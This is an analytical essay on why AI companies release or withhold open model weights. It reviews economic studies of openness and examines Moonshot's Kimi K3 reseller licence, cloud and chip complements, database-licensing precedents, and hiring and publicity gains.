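Habibi's *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), on which Jamison and Yu build, tests part of this reasoning against companies' behaviour. Habibi ran regressions on language models released before 2025 to examine how a model's performance and the type of developer related to whether the developer published the model's weights. Developers were less likely to publish a model's weights the further it was ahead of its rivals. Large technology companies were more likely to publish than other developers. Habibi also found that publishing an advanced model led to more research activity.

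Habibi then proposed a theory in which a company weighs immediate income from selling access to its model against the faster technical progress that comes from letting outsiders work on it. A company's size here means its share of all the applications that could use the model. Willingness to publish follows an inverted U, low for small companies, higher for medium-sized ones and low again for companies that own nearly all the applications.

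A toy calculation, much simpler than Habibi's theory and with invented numbers, shows how such a curve can arise. Let *a* be the company's share of applications, so outsiders own 1 − *a*. If the company publishes, outsiders improve the technology in proportion to their share and the company benefits in proportion to its own, so it gains 100 × *a* × (1 − *a*). It gives up the 30 × (1 − *a*) in fees that outsiders would have paid, and preparing the release costs a fixed 5.

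| Company's share of applications | Gain from outsiders' work | Fees given up | Fixed cost | Net result of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 27 | 5 | −23 |
| 60% | 24 | 12 | 5 | +7 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 1.5 | 5 | −1.75 |

The small company has too few applications to benefit much from better technology, so fees matter more to it. The near-monopolist would benefit from any improvement, but hardly any outsiders are left to make one.

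The regressions can't establish that a lead causes a company to close its model. A developer that plans to sell access may spend more on training from the start, and so end up with a better model that is also closed. The sample is also old, and its finding about large technology companies would have been a poor guide to 2026. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish some of the best weights available, though they are small next to Amazon or Meta.

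The finding about leads has held up better. Moonshot releases the weights of its models, which trail the best closed models, while Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their strongest models closed. Moonshot has not yet had a model that was clearly ahead, so we don't know whether it would release one.

Leisten's *Open (?) AI* (2025), as Jamison and Yu describe it, focuses on complementary products. In Leisten's theory, a closed developer sells access to its model and applications, while an open developer gives the model away and sells a service alongside it, such as hosting or a partnership with large businesses. Publishing the model can be more profitable if the service earns enough and outside developers build enough applications to raise demand for it.

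The service has to stay profitable after the weights are published. Anyone can host published weights, so competition may eliminate the profit from hosting just as customers arrive. A company is safer if rivals can't easily copy what it sells, as with Amazon's own chips. Leisten's argument is therefore a stronger case for releases by Amazon and Nvidia than by a company whose only complementary product is access to its own model.

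### Keeping a customer who could switch

Publishing can also help a competitor build its next model, because documentation, tools and working methods outlast the model they came with. The November 2026 version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* analyses this cost in a setting with an established developer, a later rival, a company that builds one application, and the application's users.

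In the first period, only the established developer has a model. It chooses a high or low fee and how open to make the model. The application company then decides how much work to put into adapting the model. More work makes the application better, so people use it more, and the developer collects its fee on each unit of use. In the second period, the rival offers an equally capable model at the low fee, and the application company either stays or switches.

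In this paper, openness is a number that covers everything that makes a model easier to adapt, including downloadable weights, documentation, tools, stable interfaces and permissive licence terms. A closed model with good documentation therefore has some openness, and a restrictive licence reduces the openness of a model with published weights.

The cost of adaptation rises with the square of the application's quality, *Q*, and falls with openness. In the second period it is

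- *cQ*² / ((1 + *kQ*₁)(1 + *η*₂)) if the application company stays, and
- *cQ*² / ((1 + *η*₁)(1 + *η*₂)) if it switches.

Here *c* sets the general level of costs, *η*₁ is the established developer's openness in the first period, and *η*₂ is the openness of the model used in the second. *Q*₁ is how much people used the application in the first period, and *k*, the strength of learning, is how much experience with a model reduces the cost of further work on it. In the basic version, this experience is useless with the rival's model, but anything the developer made public remains useful.

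Both developers charge the low fee in the second period and open their models fully, since no later competition remains to worry about. The application company then stays if

*kQ*₁ ≥ *η*₁.

Its private experience has to be worth at least as much as the public help that the developer has given the rival. This leaves the developer with three strategies:

- *Harvest*: charge the high fee, open the model fully, and accept that the customer will leave.
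- *Defend*: charge the high fee, and restrict openness just enough to keep the customer.
- *Dominate*: charge the low fee, so that the customer uses the model more and learns more, which allows greater openness without losing the customer.

In one of the paper's illustrations, the application company earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, *c* is 1 and openness can't exceed 1.5. With these numbers, the paper's formulas give the following profits for the developer.

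| Strength of learning (*k*) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Best strategy | Openness chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | Harvest | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 | Defend | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | Dominate | 1.29 |

When learning is weak, the developer can't keep the customer without giving up too much current income, so it opens fully and earns what it can. When *k* reaches about 0.19, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, and openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.3. At about 0.24, experience protects the developer so well that charging a low fee is profitable, and openness jumps back above 1.1. A developer might therefore become less open as its customers grow somewhat more attached to it, then more open again if they become very attached.

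The last stage, *Dominate*, is fragile if customers can reuse part of their experience with the rival's model, a case the paper also considers. With the same illustrative numbers, the stage disappears once the coefficient for this reusable experience passes 0.018, while the coefficient for experience with the developer's own model can be as high as 0.27. Many software developers now reach models through routing services that make switching easy, so strong attachment to one model family may be uncommon.

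A larger problem is that the theory, when applied to weights, leaves out customers who run the model themselves and hosts that sell access more cheaply. This amounts to setting *s* at 100% in the profit inequality. *Harvest* depends on that assumption, because a developer can't charge a high fee for a fully open model if another host sells the same model for little more than the cost of computing. The strategy therefore fits a well-documented closed model better than it fits Kimi or DeepSeek. The paper does add a delayed cost to the comparison, since a company that loses no sales today may still be making it easier for customers to leave later.

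The paper also considers a developer that owns the application. This developer always chooses full openness because its application must use its own model. Meta is in a similar position, since it puts its models into its own social networks. But the result follows almost directly from the assumption that the application can't switch models, and the theory leaves out outside competitors that could use the published model against the owner.

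Subsidies for using AI can make a developer more or less open. A small subsidy can move a developer from *Defend* to *Harvest*, which makes it fully open. It can also move a developer from *Dominate* to *Defend*, and the developer then raises its fee by more than the subsidy and becomes less open. A forecaster therefore can't assume that public subsidies for AI adoption will encourage open releases.

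### Inferring long-run value from companies' choices

Jamison and Yu work backwards from what companies have released to the profits that would justify it. Their data cover 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They score each model on six aspects of openness: the weights, the licence, information about the training data, information about the design, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running it. The average score can range from 0 to 1. Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B scores 0.92 and DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.42, although both have public weights.

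They first estimate how openness affects adoption, which they measure by counting the developers on Hugging Face who build on a model each month. The estimated effect of openness on the logarithm of relative adoption is

6.453 − 14.923*q*,

where *q* is the model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. For the median model, with a *q* of 0.169, the effect is about +3.9. It reaches zero at a *q* of 0.43, and for the best model in the sample, at 0.575, it is about −2.1. More openness therefore goes with more adoption for most models and with less for the best ones. Jamison and Yu suggest that the best models need too much computing power for most developers to run, so the freedom to do so is worth less.

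The second step links adoption to the quality of the company's next model. Developers who build on a model publish fine-tuning methods and data and report faults, all of which the company can use. Jamison and Yu estimate that 100 more of these developers are associated with a 0.05 increase in the next model's quality, which is large compared with the median quality of 0.169.

This estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models and is statistically weak. It also can't hold far outside the sample, in which no model had more than 178 such developers, because at the same rate 2,000 developers would add a full point on a scale that ends at 1. Rivals may share the benefit, since they can read the same public methods and fault reports. The company also can't see how customers use a downloaded copy, as it can when the model runs on its own servers.

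The last step rests on a standard condition for maximum profit. If a company has chosen the most profitable degree of openness, then a little more openness must cost exactly as much as it brings in:

extra cost = extra immediate gain + extra long-run gain.

Jamison and Yu find that the immediate gains cover less than half of the cost. They conclude that companies expect to recover the rest from later models, which will be better and attract more customers because outsiders worked on the earlier ones. They find a clear immediate gain for only one of the four developers, Qwen. The estimates for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Qwen's gain fits Leisten's theory, since Qwen's developer, Alibaba, has a large cloud business ready to serve people who adopt its models.

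A serious weakness of the method is that it calculates long-run value as whatever remains after the immediate gains. If a company publishes weights because its investors are overoptimistic or its founders like open science, the method still counts the remainder as expected future profit. *Open Weight Durability* attributes the same releases to overinvestment and prestige, and these data can't show which explanation is right. This matters a lot for a forecast, because expected profit from later models could keep companies publishing for years, while overinvestment lasts only as long as investors stay overoptimistic.

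Jamison and Yu don't observe the cost of openness either. They assume that each adopter brings an immediate gain of 2.5 units, then choose the cost that best explains companies' behaviour under that assumption. When they later estimate the immediate gain, they get 0.03, about 80 times smaller than the value they assumed. Putting the new figure into the first step and repeating the process might have resolved the conflict, but they found this procedure numerically unstable.

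They also tried starting values of 1 and 5, and the coefficient for long-run value came out at 0.05 in one case and 3,449 in the other. They report that long-run gains were still the larger part of the total in both cases. The direction of their finding may therefore hold, but a forecaster could not use "less than half" as a measurement in the inequality.

Every model in the sample also has public weights and gets full marks for them, so the study only compares more permissive releases with less permissive ones. It can show why a company that publishes its weights might also choose a generous licence, but it offers only indirect evidence about when a company would stop publishing them.

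### Whether the incentive falls as models improve

Habibi finds that it does, at least for a model that outperforms its rivals. Jamison and Yu appear at first to find the opposite. They estimate from the data that the "frontier proximity penalty", an extra cost of openness that grows as a model approaches the frontier, is almost zero.

Jamison and Yu warn against taking that zero literally. Their adoption formula already makes the benefit of openness fall as quality rises, which accounts for most of the pattern that the penalty might otherwise explain. In their sample, average openness declined as models approached the frontier, and so did the immediate and long-run gains from openness. Their theory also gives companies near the frontier a reason to be more open, because each further improvement in quality is worth more to a company whose models are already good. In their data, this was not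 enough to keep models near the frontier as open as the rest. On balance, their evidence leans towards Habibi's position.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* doesn't show whether improvements in capability weaken the incentive to release weights, because it assumes that competing models are equally capable. In the paper, the developer becomes less open and then more open as customers' experience grows more valuable, which could happen even if no model improved. In Leisten's theory, the effect of better models depends on what the company sells. A better free model may raise demand for hosting or chips by as much as it raises the price the company could charge for a closed one.

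Part of the disagreement arises because "better" can mean two things. If every developer improves at the same pace, leads stay the same length. Monthly earnings from a closed model probably rise, because customers will pay more for a more useful model, but the gains from openness may rise too. These studies don't show that earnings will rise more than those gains. If one company instead pulls ahead of everyone else's open weights, its lead lengthens, which directly weakens the case for publishing. Habibi's regressions and the behaviour of today's frontier companies both support this effect.

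Forecasters should therefore give more weight to a company's lead and its sales of access than to the general progress of AI. On that basis, Moonshot is more likely than Amazon to stop releasing weights. Moonshot had the best open-weight model of December 2026, so it has the most to lose by giving its next one away, and it has no chip or cloud business to make up for the lost sales.

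## Gains from customers, complementary products and licence fees

Publishing weights can bring in money directly through customers who start with the free model, extra sales of chips or cloud computing, and reseller fees. Sales of chips and cloud computing look most likely to grow as models improve. Reseller fees may matter more to a forecast for the next few years, because Moonshot has no chip or cloud business.

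### Customers who start with free weights

Moonshot's first model, Kimi 1, was closed. According to the technology blog Interconnected, it attracted so few users that the company published the weights of its later models, which programmers gradually found to be good and cheap. CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts, passed $100 million after the release of Kimi K2.5. Publishing the weights probably helped, but Moonshot's models also improved a great deal over those years, so a closed Kimi K2.5 might have sold well too.

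An open-weight model can become popular with developers without earning its company income. Llama gave Meta influence over other developers, but Meta's rivals earned more revenue by selling access, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

Alibaba has the largest adoption figures. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports the company's own count of more than 460 Qwen models, over 3 billion downloads and over 300,000 derivatives, which are models that other people made by altering Qwen's weights. Income is hard to infer from these numbers because one business can download the same file hundreds of times as it sets up servers, many derivatives are compressed copies, and nobody has to pay Alibaba for either.

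Shares of token use come closer to counting customers. Millward reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November on a gateway that Databricks, a data company, offers businesses for sending requests to many different models. Databricks sells mainly to established businesses, so its figures probably depend less on developers looking for low prices than those from Vercel and OpenRouter. But a model's share of tokens can differ from its share of spending. If an open-weight token costs a fifth as much as a closed one (an invented ratio), 30.9% of tokens comes to about 8% of spending, and part of that goes to outside hosts rather than the models' developers.

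Adoption also gives a company little reason to publish its best model. Most of Qwen's 3 billion downloads must be of models that people can run without a data centre. Alibaba published one of these, Qwen3.8-27B, with all its abilities and a standard open-source licence. It held more back from its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the downloadable weights handle only text and lack the hosted version's million-token context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once), although Nvidia's instructions for running the model list a context of up to a million tokens. Customers who want the model to read images therefore have to go to Alibaba.

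A company could therefore stop releasing the weights of frontier-level models, continue releasing those of small models, and keep most of its downloads. Google and OpenAI already release weights only for their smaller models. Jamison and Yu's estimates are consistent with this: among the best models in their sample, more openness was associated with less adoption.

As models get larger, more customers have to buy hosting. This expands the market for a developer's paid service, but the developer has to share that market with other hosts.

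### Whether customers stay

Supporters of open weights often argue that the tools outsiders build around a model family keep users with that family. *Open Weight Durability* accepts that outsiders' work was valuable a few years ago, and cites llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. But it objects that most models are now "basically the same" and fit into the same software, including software for closed models.

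The installation instructions for recent models support the objection. Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3 explains how to run it with vLLM or SGLang, two free programs for serving models, and how to send it requests in OpenAI's format. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists the same two programs, and Amazon supplies Ergo ready to run on both. A customer who buys access from a host with several such models can often switch between them by changing the model name in a settings file and checking that the answers are still good enough.

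Cost overruns are also pushing companies towards cheaper models. In a Capgemini survey that Millward cites, 59% of senior executives said their AI spending had significantly exceeded expectations or budgets, by 24% on average. The growth on Databricks' gateway benefits open-weight developers, but customers who arrived within four months could leave as quickly.

A customer who retrains a model loses more by switching to another. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, built its Composer 2 model by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 much further. Moonshot confirmed this in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026). Cursor can't transfer the altered weights to another model family, but it can keep using its copy without buying Moonshot's next model. When it wants a stronger base model, it will have to repeat the training whichever family it picks, so it is tied to Kimi for roughly one generation.

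On this evidence the swapping objection mostly holds, and *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* implies that a developer whose customers can switch this easily should earn what it can now and expect them to leave. A company could still sell them something harder to copy, such as customised models. Thinking Machines does this, and *Open Weight Durability* describes the business as promising but unproven. Customisation requires good open weights, but a different company could release them.

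### Chips and cloud computing

Two products are complementary if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Models and computing power are complementary because every answer uses both. Suppose, for illustration, that a closed model costs $10 per million tokens, of which $4 pays for computing and $6 is the developer's margin. Then an equally good open-weight model appears and hosts compete to sell it at $5, so customers use twice as many tokens.

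| For each million tokens used at first | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 1 million | 2 million |
| Customers' total spending | $10 | $10 |
| Spending on computing | $4 | $8 |
| Developer's margin | $6 | $0 |
| Hosts' margin | $0 | $2 |

Customers still spend $10, but the money now goes to the owners of the computers instead of the developer. A start-up that published this model would lose its whole margin. A company that made both the model and the computers would lose $6 of margin but gain $4 of computer sales, and might also get the $2 if it was the host. The gain in computer sales depends on the extra use, because if customers had kept using one million tokens, spending on computing would have stayed at $4.

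Nvidia makes chips for nearly everyone in the industry, so it gains from extra use of models almost wherever it happens. *Open Weight Durability* points out that open models give people something to run on Nvidia's chips and help ensure that models run efficiently on them. Nvidia can benefit from other companies' models as well as its own. For example, it publishes instructions for running Qwen3.8-Max on its GB300 systems and notes that a model of this size needs data-centre-scale computing, which Nvidia sells.

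While Chinese companies give away better models than Nvidia's own Nemotron models, Nvidia gets most of the benefit without the expense of matching them. This may explain why it has not kept Nemotron near the frontier. In Amazon's tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 0.0 on a set of command-line tasks where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.3. It came closer on a test of office work, with 78.7 to Kimi's 89.0. If the Chinese companies stopped, Nvidia would have a stronger reason to train a frontier-level model itself. Anyone forecasting the end of all frontier-level releases should allow for that, although Nvidia may not be able to build such a model.

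Amazon's case is less clear, because it gains only when customers run a model on Amazon's computers. In its cloud, Ergo runs on Amazon's Trainium3 chip, and a faster version, now in preview, adds a second Amazon chip. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on models and chips, said the company would "also be optimizing other models" for the second chip, which implies that it has already optimized Ergo for it. Anyone may run Ergo elsewhere, but customers who want the faster speed have to use Amazon's cloud.

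A cloud business can also be a reason to keep a model closed. If the best model for programming were available only on Amazon's cloud, customers would move there to get it. Alibaba has tried this by selling the most advanced version of Qwen only through its own cloud, according to Interconnected. Amazon has little to gain from exclusivity while Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it would have more to gain if Ergo had a long lead. Nvidia has less to gain from an exclusive model, even with a long lead, because it sells chips to all the big clouds and wants their customers to use more of those chips.

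Better models should strengthen the motive to release weights in order to sell complementary products. They take on longer tasks, which use more tokens and therefore more computing, so chip and cloud sales can grow along with the access sales a company gives up by publishing. A start-up's lost access sales also grow, but it has no comparable gain to offset them. The gain from complementary products may also go to another company. Meta tuned Muse Spark Open to run on two Mac Studio desktop computers, and Apple gets the money from selling them.

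### The Kimi K3 licence

Start-ups have begun to look for an offset in reseller fees. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, in July 2025, let anyone host the model and asked only that very large products display its name. For Kimi K3, a year later, Moonshot added a condition for companies that sell access. The licence first grants everyone the right to use, copy, alter and sell the software, including the weights, at no charge. Moonshot AI then sets out five numbered clauses:

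1. Every copy must carry the copyright notice, and users must obey the law.
2. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it, or an affiliate, runs a "Model as a Service" business and the whole group's revenue passes $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. Such a business gives outsiders access to a model and meaningful control over what goes into it.
3. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".
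4. The second and third clauses don't apply to purely internal use, or to anyone who gets the model through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.
5. Moonshot gives no warranty and accepts no liability.

The $20 million threshold applies to a group's total revenue, so nearly every established host exceeds it. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low". Amazon would have to sign an agreement even if it sold only a few dollars' worth of Kimi. A host with total revenue of $5 million wouldn't have to, and neither would a bank of any size that ran the model for its own staff.

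The definition of a Model as a Service business excludes companies that build Kimi K3 into a particular product feature, such as a writing tool, and companies that only route customers' requests to a model someone else hosts. A company like Cursor, which offers a finished product built on the model, would therefore probably avoid the fee, though it might have to show Kimi's name.

The licence doesn't set a price. The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, a Reuters report from August 2026, says Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the three companies' revenue from services that use the model. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not yet agreed on the revenue split, Moonshot's access to data, or how to audit the number of tokens sold. Some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements.

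The sums could be large for a company of Moonshot's size. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, a Chinese analysis of the talks, calculates that $1 billion of outside sales would bring Moonshot $200 million at a 20% share and $300 million at 30%. Moonshot's recurring revenue had passed $100 million by April, half the lower figure.

### Why Moonshot needs other companies' computers

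A developer usually loses money when a customer buys its model from another host. Moonshot may not, because it has too few chips to serve everyone who wants Kimi. It had to pause new sign-ups after Kimi K3 launched, according to Interconnected. If a customer it turns away goes to an outside host, Moonshot collects a fee it would not otherwise have earned.

Kimi K3 sells for $15 per million output tokens. If computing costs half of that, Moonshot makes $7.50 on each million tokens it sells itself, and $4.50 if an outside host sells them at the same price and pays Moonshot 30% of the revenue. Moonshot therefore earns more by selling the tokens itself when it has spare chips. When all its chips are busy, it can't serve more customers, so the host's fee is income it would otherwise not get.

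The hosts do a lot of work for their share. According to Wallstreetcn, DigitalOcean chose the hardware for Kimi K3, tuned the software and checked the results against Moonshot's benchmarks. Together AI, another American host, runs Kimi on its own computers in the United States and has arranged to offer Moonshot's future open-weight models. Such hosts also reach customers who won't send confidential data to a Chinese company.

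The fee also partly protects Moonshot's own prices. A host that pays 30% of its revenue to Moonshot and spends $7 on computing per million tokens has to charge at least $10 to break even. Willison found that seven providers offered Kimi K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights, most of them at exactly Moonshot's price. Hosts with different costs would normally undercut one another. Wallstreetcn found no evidence that Moonshot had set a common price, and early scarcity could also explain the matching prices.

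Moonshot could, however, collect such fees without publishing the weights, by sending them privately to a dozen cloud companies under contract. Publishing also lets people try the model for free, lets small hosts and researchers use it, and reassures buyers who want to be able to switch providers. Reseller fees therefore lower the cost of publishing but aren't themselves a reason to publish. A company that had signed up all the big clouds could keep its next model's weights private and still be paid.

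A company may have little temptation to close a model as large as Kimi K3, which few customers can run themselves. If nearly everyone has to use a host, and nearly every host has to pay, Moonshot already collects fees on most of the model's use, and closing it would add little revenue. This holds only while such models are difficult to run, and Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights, already fits on two desktop computers.

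### Alibaba, Meta and the developers that charge nothing

Alibaba adopted similar terms for Qwen3.8-Max in August. A host needs a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million in 12 months. So does an "AI work assistant" business, which covers programming tools and office software. Alibaba can therefore charge companies like Cursor that probably fall outside Moonshot's clause. Forkast's *Alibaba pioneers revenue share on open weight models* reports that Alibaba was still negotiating its rate.

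Alibaba's terms are stricter than the permissive Apache 2.0 licence of earlier open Qwen models, as Forkast notes, but looser than those for the top Qwen models it had sold only through its cloud. Charging a licence fee can therefore be a move towards openness as well as away from it.

Meta says the licence for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". This wording implies that some developers have to pay or ask permission, but the announcement gives no threshold or rate. Several hosts named in the announcement also serve Kimi K3.

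Other developers impose no fee, which limits what Moonshot and Alibaba can charge.

| Model | What a large host must do |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Sign an agreement if group revenue exceeds $20 million a year; Moonshot has asked for up to 30% of sales |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Obtain a licence if revenue exceeds $50 million a year; rate under negotiation |
| Muse Spark Open | Follow "limited commercial terms" |
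| GLM-5.3 | Pass a safety review by Z.ai if group revenue exceeds $10 billion a year |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Pay nothing |
| Ergo | Pay nothing, but follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy |

A host will pay for Kimi only while its customers value it more than the best model without a fee. If customers would pay at most $2 more per million tokens for Kimi, the host will drop it when the fee is $3. Wallstreetcn treats 30% as the most a developer with a strong model can ask, and expects the developer's bargaining power to fall once a rival with a looser licence catches up. Amazon, one of the three companies in the August talks, has since published Ergo, so it can now sell a strong open-weight model of its own without paying Moonshot.

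Licence fee income should rise as better models sell more, but the rate a developer can charge depends on its lead over models without fees. Keeping a model closed is also most profitable when that lead is long. Fees therefore add most to the incentive to release weights when the lead is moderate, so that hosts will pay for the model but keeping it closed would not earn much more.

### The precedent of database companies

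Database companies faced the same problem a few years earlier. They published their code, and Amazon and other cloud companies sold it as a service without paying them. In 2018 MongoDB switched to a licence under which anyone selling its database as a service must publish the code of the entire service, which no large cloud company wanted to do. Similar terms were adopted by Elastic, which makes search software, in 2021 and by the database company Redis in 2024.

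The cloud companies mostly didn't pay. Amazon built its own service compatible with MongoDB. It also took the last freely licensed version of Elastic's software and developed it separately as OpenSearch. When Redis changed its terms, Amazon, Google and others backed Valkey, a similar copy of Redis. Elastic restored an open-source licence as an option in 2024, and Redis did the same in 2025. MongoDB kept its restrictions and built its own large hosting business.

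AI developers are safer than database companies from this kind of copying. Engineers can maintain and improve an old database for years, but an old model falls behind within months, and replacing it means paying for a new training run. AI developers are more exposed to losing customers, however, because a company can often change models without the delay and risk of moving its records and software to a different database.

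The database companies also had a different aim from Moonshot's. They wanted to stop cloud providers from reselling their products so that they could sell hosting themselves, whereas Moonshot wants cloud providers to resell Kimi and pay for it, because it is short of chips. Still, all three database companies kept publishing their source code after restricting its use. Three cases are weak evidence, but they count against treating a new reseller fee as a sign that a company is about to close its models.

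### Collecting the fee

The unsettled copyright status of weights could make reseller fees hard to enforce. A developer can argue that its staff made creative choices in designing the model and selecting its data. A host could reply that an automatic process produced the weights and that copyright protects only what people create. If the host won, Moonshot would have to rely on contract law, and a company that got the weights from a third party without accepting any terms might owe Moonshot nothing.

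Signed agreements avoid the question, and they can be more restrictive than the public licence. The Kimi K3 licence doesn't ban using the model to build a competitor, but Databricks' terms for customers who use Kimi models through its service do, and they describe the models as "proprietary". A contract also gives the US government a clearer way to block the business, which might deter a host from signing.

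Large hosts have reasons to pay the fee however the courts rule. They want Moonshot's technical help, prompt access to its next model and certified status, which exempts their customers from having to display Kimi's name. They are also easy to sue. A small host in a country with weak courts could ignore the fee, but it would struggle to win the business customers who spend the most.

Measuring what a large host owes is harder. A big company may buy Kimi as part of a yearly cloud contract with discounts across dozens of products, and Wallstreetcn points out that someone has to decide how much of the total to attribute to Kimi. Moonshot needs usage records to check that figure, but the cloud company has to protect its customers' data. A fee per token would be simpler than a share of revenue, though Moonshot would still need to trust the host's count.

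Kimi K3 is open-weight, and Moonshot uses that term rather than "open source", as Willison notes. Some users deny that a model on these terms is open. In *Bemol*, a discussion thread on Kimi K3's Hugging Face page, one user calls it "a licensable model" because larger companies need permission to serve it. That complaint is fair if "open" means that anyone may build a hosting business on the weights. The fee affects most buyers only through the price their host charges. The licence matters more if they want to change hosts, because every large alternative also needs Moonshot's agreement, which Moonshot could refuse.

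## Gains from hiring, publicity and undercutting rivals

Companies may also publish weights to make hiring easier, attract users and investors through publicity, and push rivals to lower their prices. These benefits don't appear in sales figures and belong to *G*, the other gains in the profit inequality. Publicity is worth most to a little-known company, and undercutting rivals is worth most to a company that sells little access to its own models, so both gains tend to shrink as an open developer succeeds.

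### Hiring

Researchers value published work partly because their next job depends on what outsiders can see. An engineer at an open developer can point to a model that thousands of people have tested, while one at a closed laboratory can describe a model only in general terms. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), based on interviews with people from 14 open model projects, lists career advancement among their motives. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* estimates the effect of visibility by comparing researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar researchers whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. A release also shows competitors which researchers to recruit.

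Company leaders say openness helps them hire. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in early 2024 that people want to work on widely adopted open systems, which "helps us recruit the best people", according to VentureBeat's *Inside Meta's AI strategy*. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a July 2024 interview that open source earns the company respect and that engineers feel a sense of accomplishment when others follow their work. But when the interviewer asked how DeepSeek stays attractive to researchers, Liang credited the difficulty of its problems. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translates the interview, anyone on the team could also use the company's chips without approval, a perk that might by itself draw researchers to a closed company.

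This is testimony from people with a policy to defend, and nobody seems to have measured how publishing weights affects recruitment. The closest studies are about publishing papers. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compares the job offers each postdoctoral biologist received, which holds ability constant, and finds that firms that let scientists publish offered about 25% less pay. *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Ahmed) uses 200 million job ads and 1.1 million publications to show that American AI firms publish more when they are recruiting, mainly in the fields where they want staff. Firms therefore seem to treat publication as part of what they offer recruits. A Linux Foundation survey (2025), in which 84% of organisations called open-source culture highly effective for keeping staff, adds little because it collects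 opinions and the foundation promotes open source.

Stern's discount gives a rough upper limit on the hiring gain from releasing weights. Suppose an AI company employs 200 researchers who would otherwise cost $1 million a year each. A 25% discount would save it $50 million a year. In the earlier worked example, releasing the weights cost $24 million a month in lost sales, so the saving would offset the loss from giving up a lead of about two months. The true gain is probably smaller, because publishing papers may secure most of the discount even if the company keeps its weights private.

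Pay can also outweigh the freedom to publish. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) finds that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001. Researchers move to industry even though they publish less after moving. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had reasons to exaggerate, but if the figure is even roughly right, releasing Llama models for free for two years had not made Meta attractive enough to hire these staff at ordinary pay.

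Hiring is therefore a real but small reason to publish weights, and it may be shrinking. In a recording of a May 2026 meeting with investors, Liang said that the shortage of AI talent was temporary and had eased greatly. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates part of the recording, which DeepSeek has not confirmed. A forecaster could check where the people named on open developers' technical reports work a year later. If many have left for closed laboratories, or if a company stops publishing weights and still hires well, publishing weights has become less useful for hiring.

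### Publicity and funding

Publishing the weights lets anyone check an unknown company's high test score, which buyers and investors would otherwise have little reason to believe. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* gives a similarly practical reason for the first Chinese releases: the companies needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area.

DeepSeek is the best-known success. In January 2025 its app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's app store (Burleigh, 2025, *DeepSeek's CEO came out of nowhere to challenge Jensen Huang*). By May 2026 DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, which valued it at about $54.3 billion before the new money, according to a Chinese report that Sinocism (2026) translated. Tencent put in 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. They are unlikely to have paid that much for a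 stake in an obscure laboratory. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied 20 billion yuan himself, so the valuation isn't purely an outside judgement, and the round came 16 months after the release that made DeepSeek famous.

Moonshot raised $2 billion in the same month at a valuation of more than $20 billion. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) puts the company's annual recurring revenue at over $200 million, so investors valued it at roughly 100 times revenue. At that ratio, a release that raises investors' expectations can be worth far more to a company than the sales the company gives up. This benefit lasts only while investors reward attention more than income.

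It is hard to tell how much of the attention comes from publishing weights and how much from having a good model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how demand for Kimi K3 forced Moonshot to pause new sign-ups within three days of the launch. The weights weren't due for another week. Alibaba's shares rose by as much as 5.4% the day after it previewed Qwen3.8-Max, when it had promised the weights but not released them. Promises of openness may have helped in both cases, but a well-known company could probably get much of this publicity from a closed launch.

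Strong open-weight models have also become so common that releasing another one no longer attracts much attention. In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight and came from five different Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Kimi K3 still drew attention because it was clearly the best of them. Publicity now goes mainly to the company with the leading model, which also has the most sales to lose by releasing its weights.

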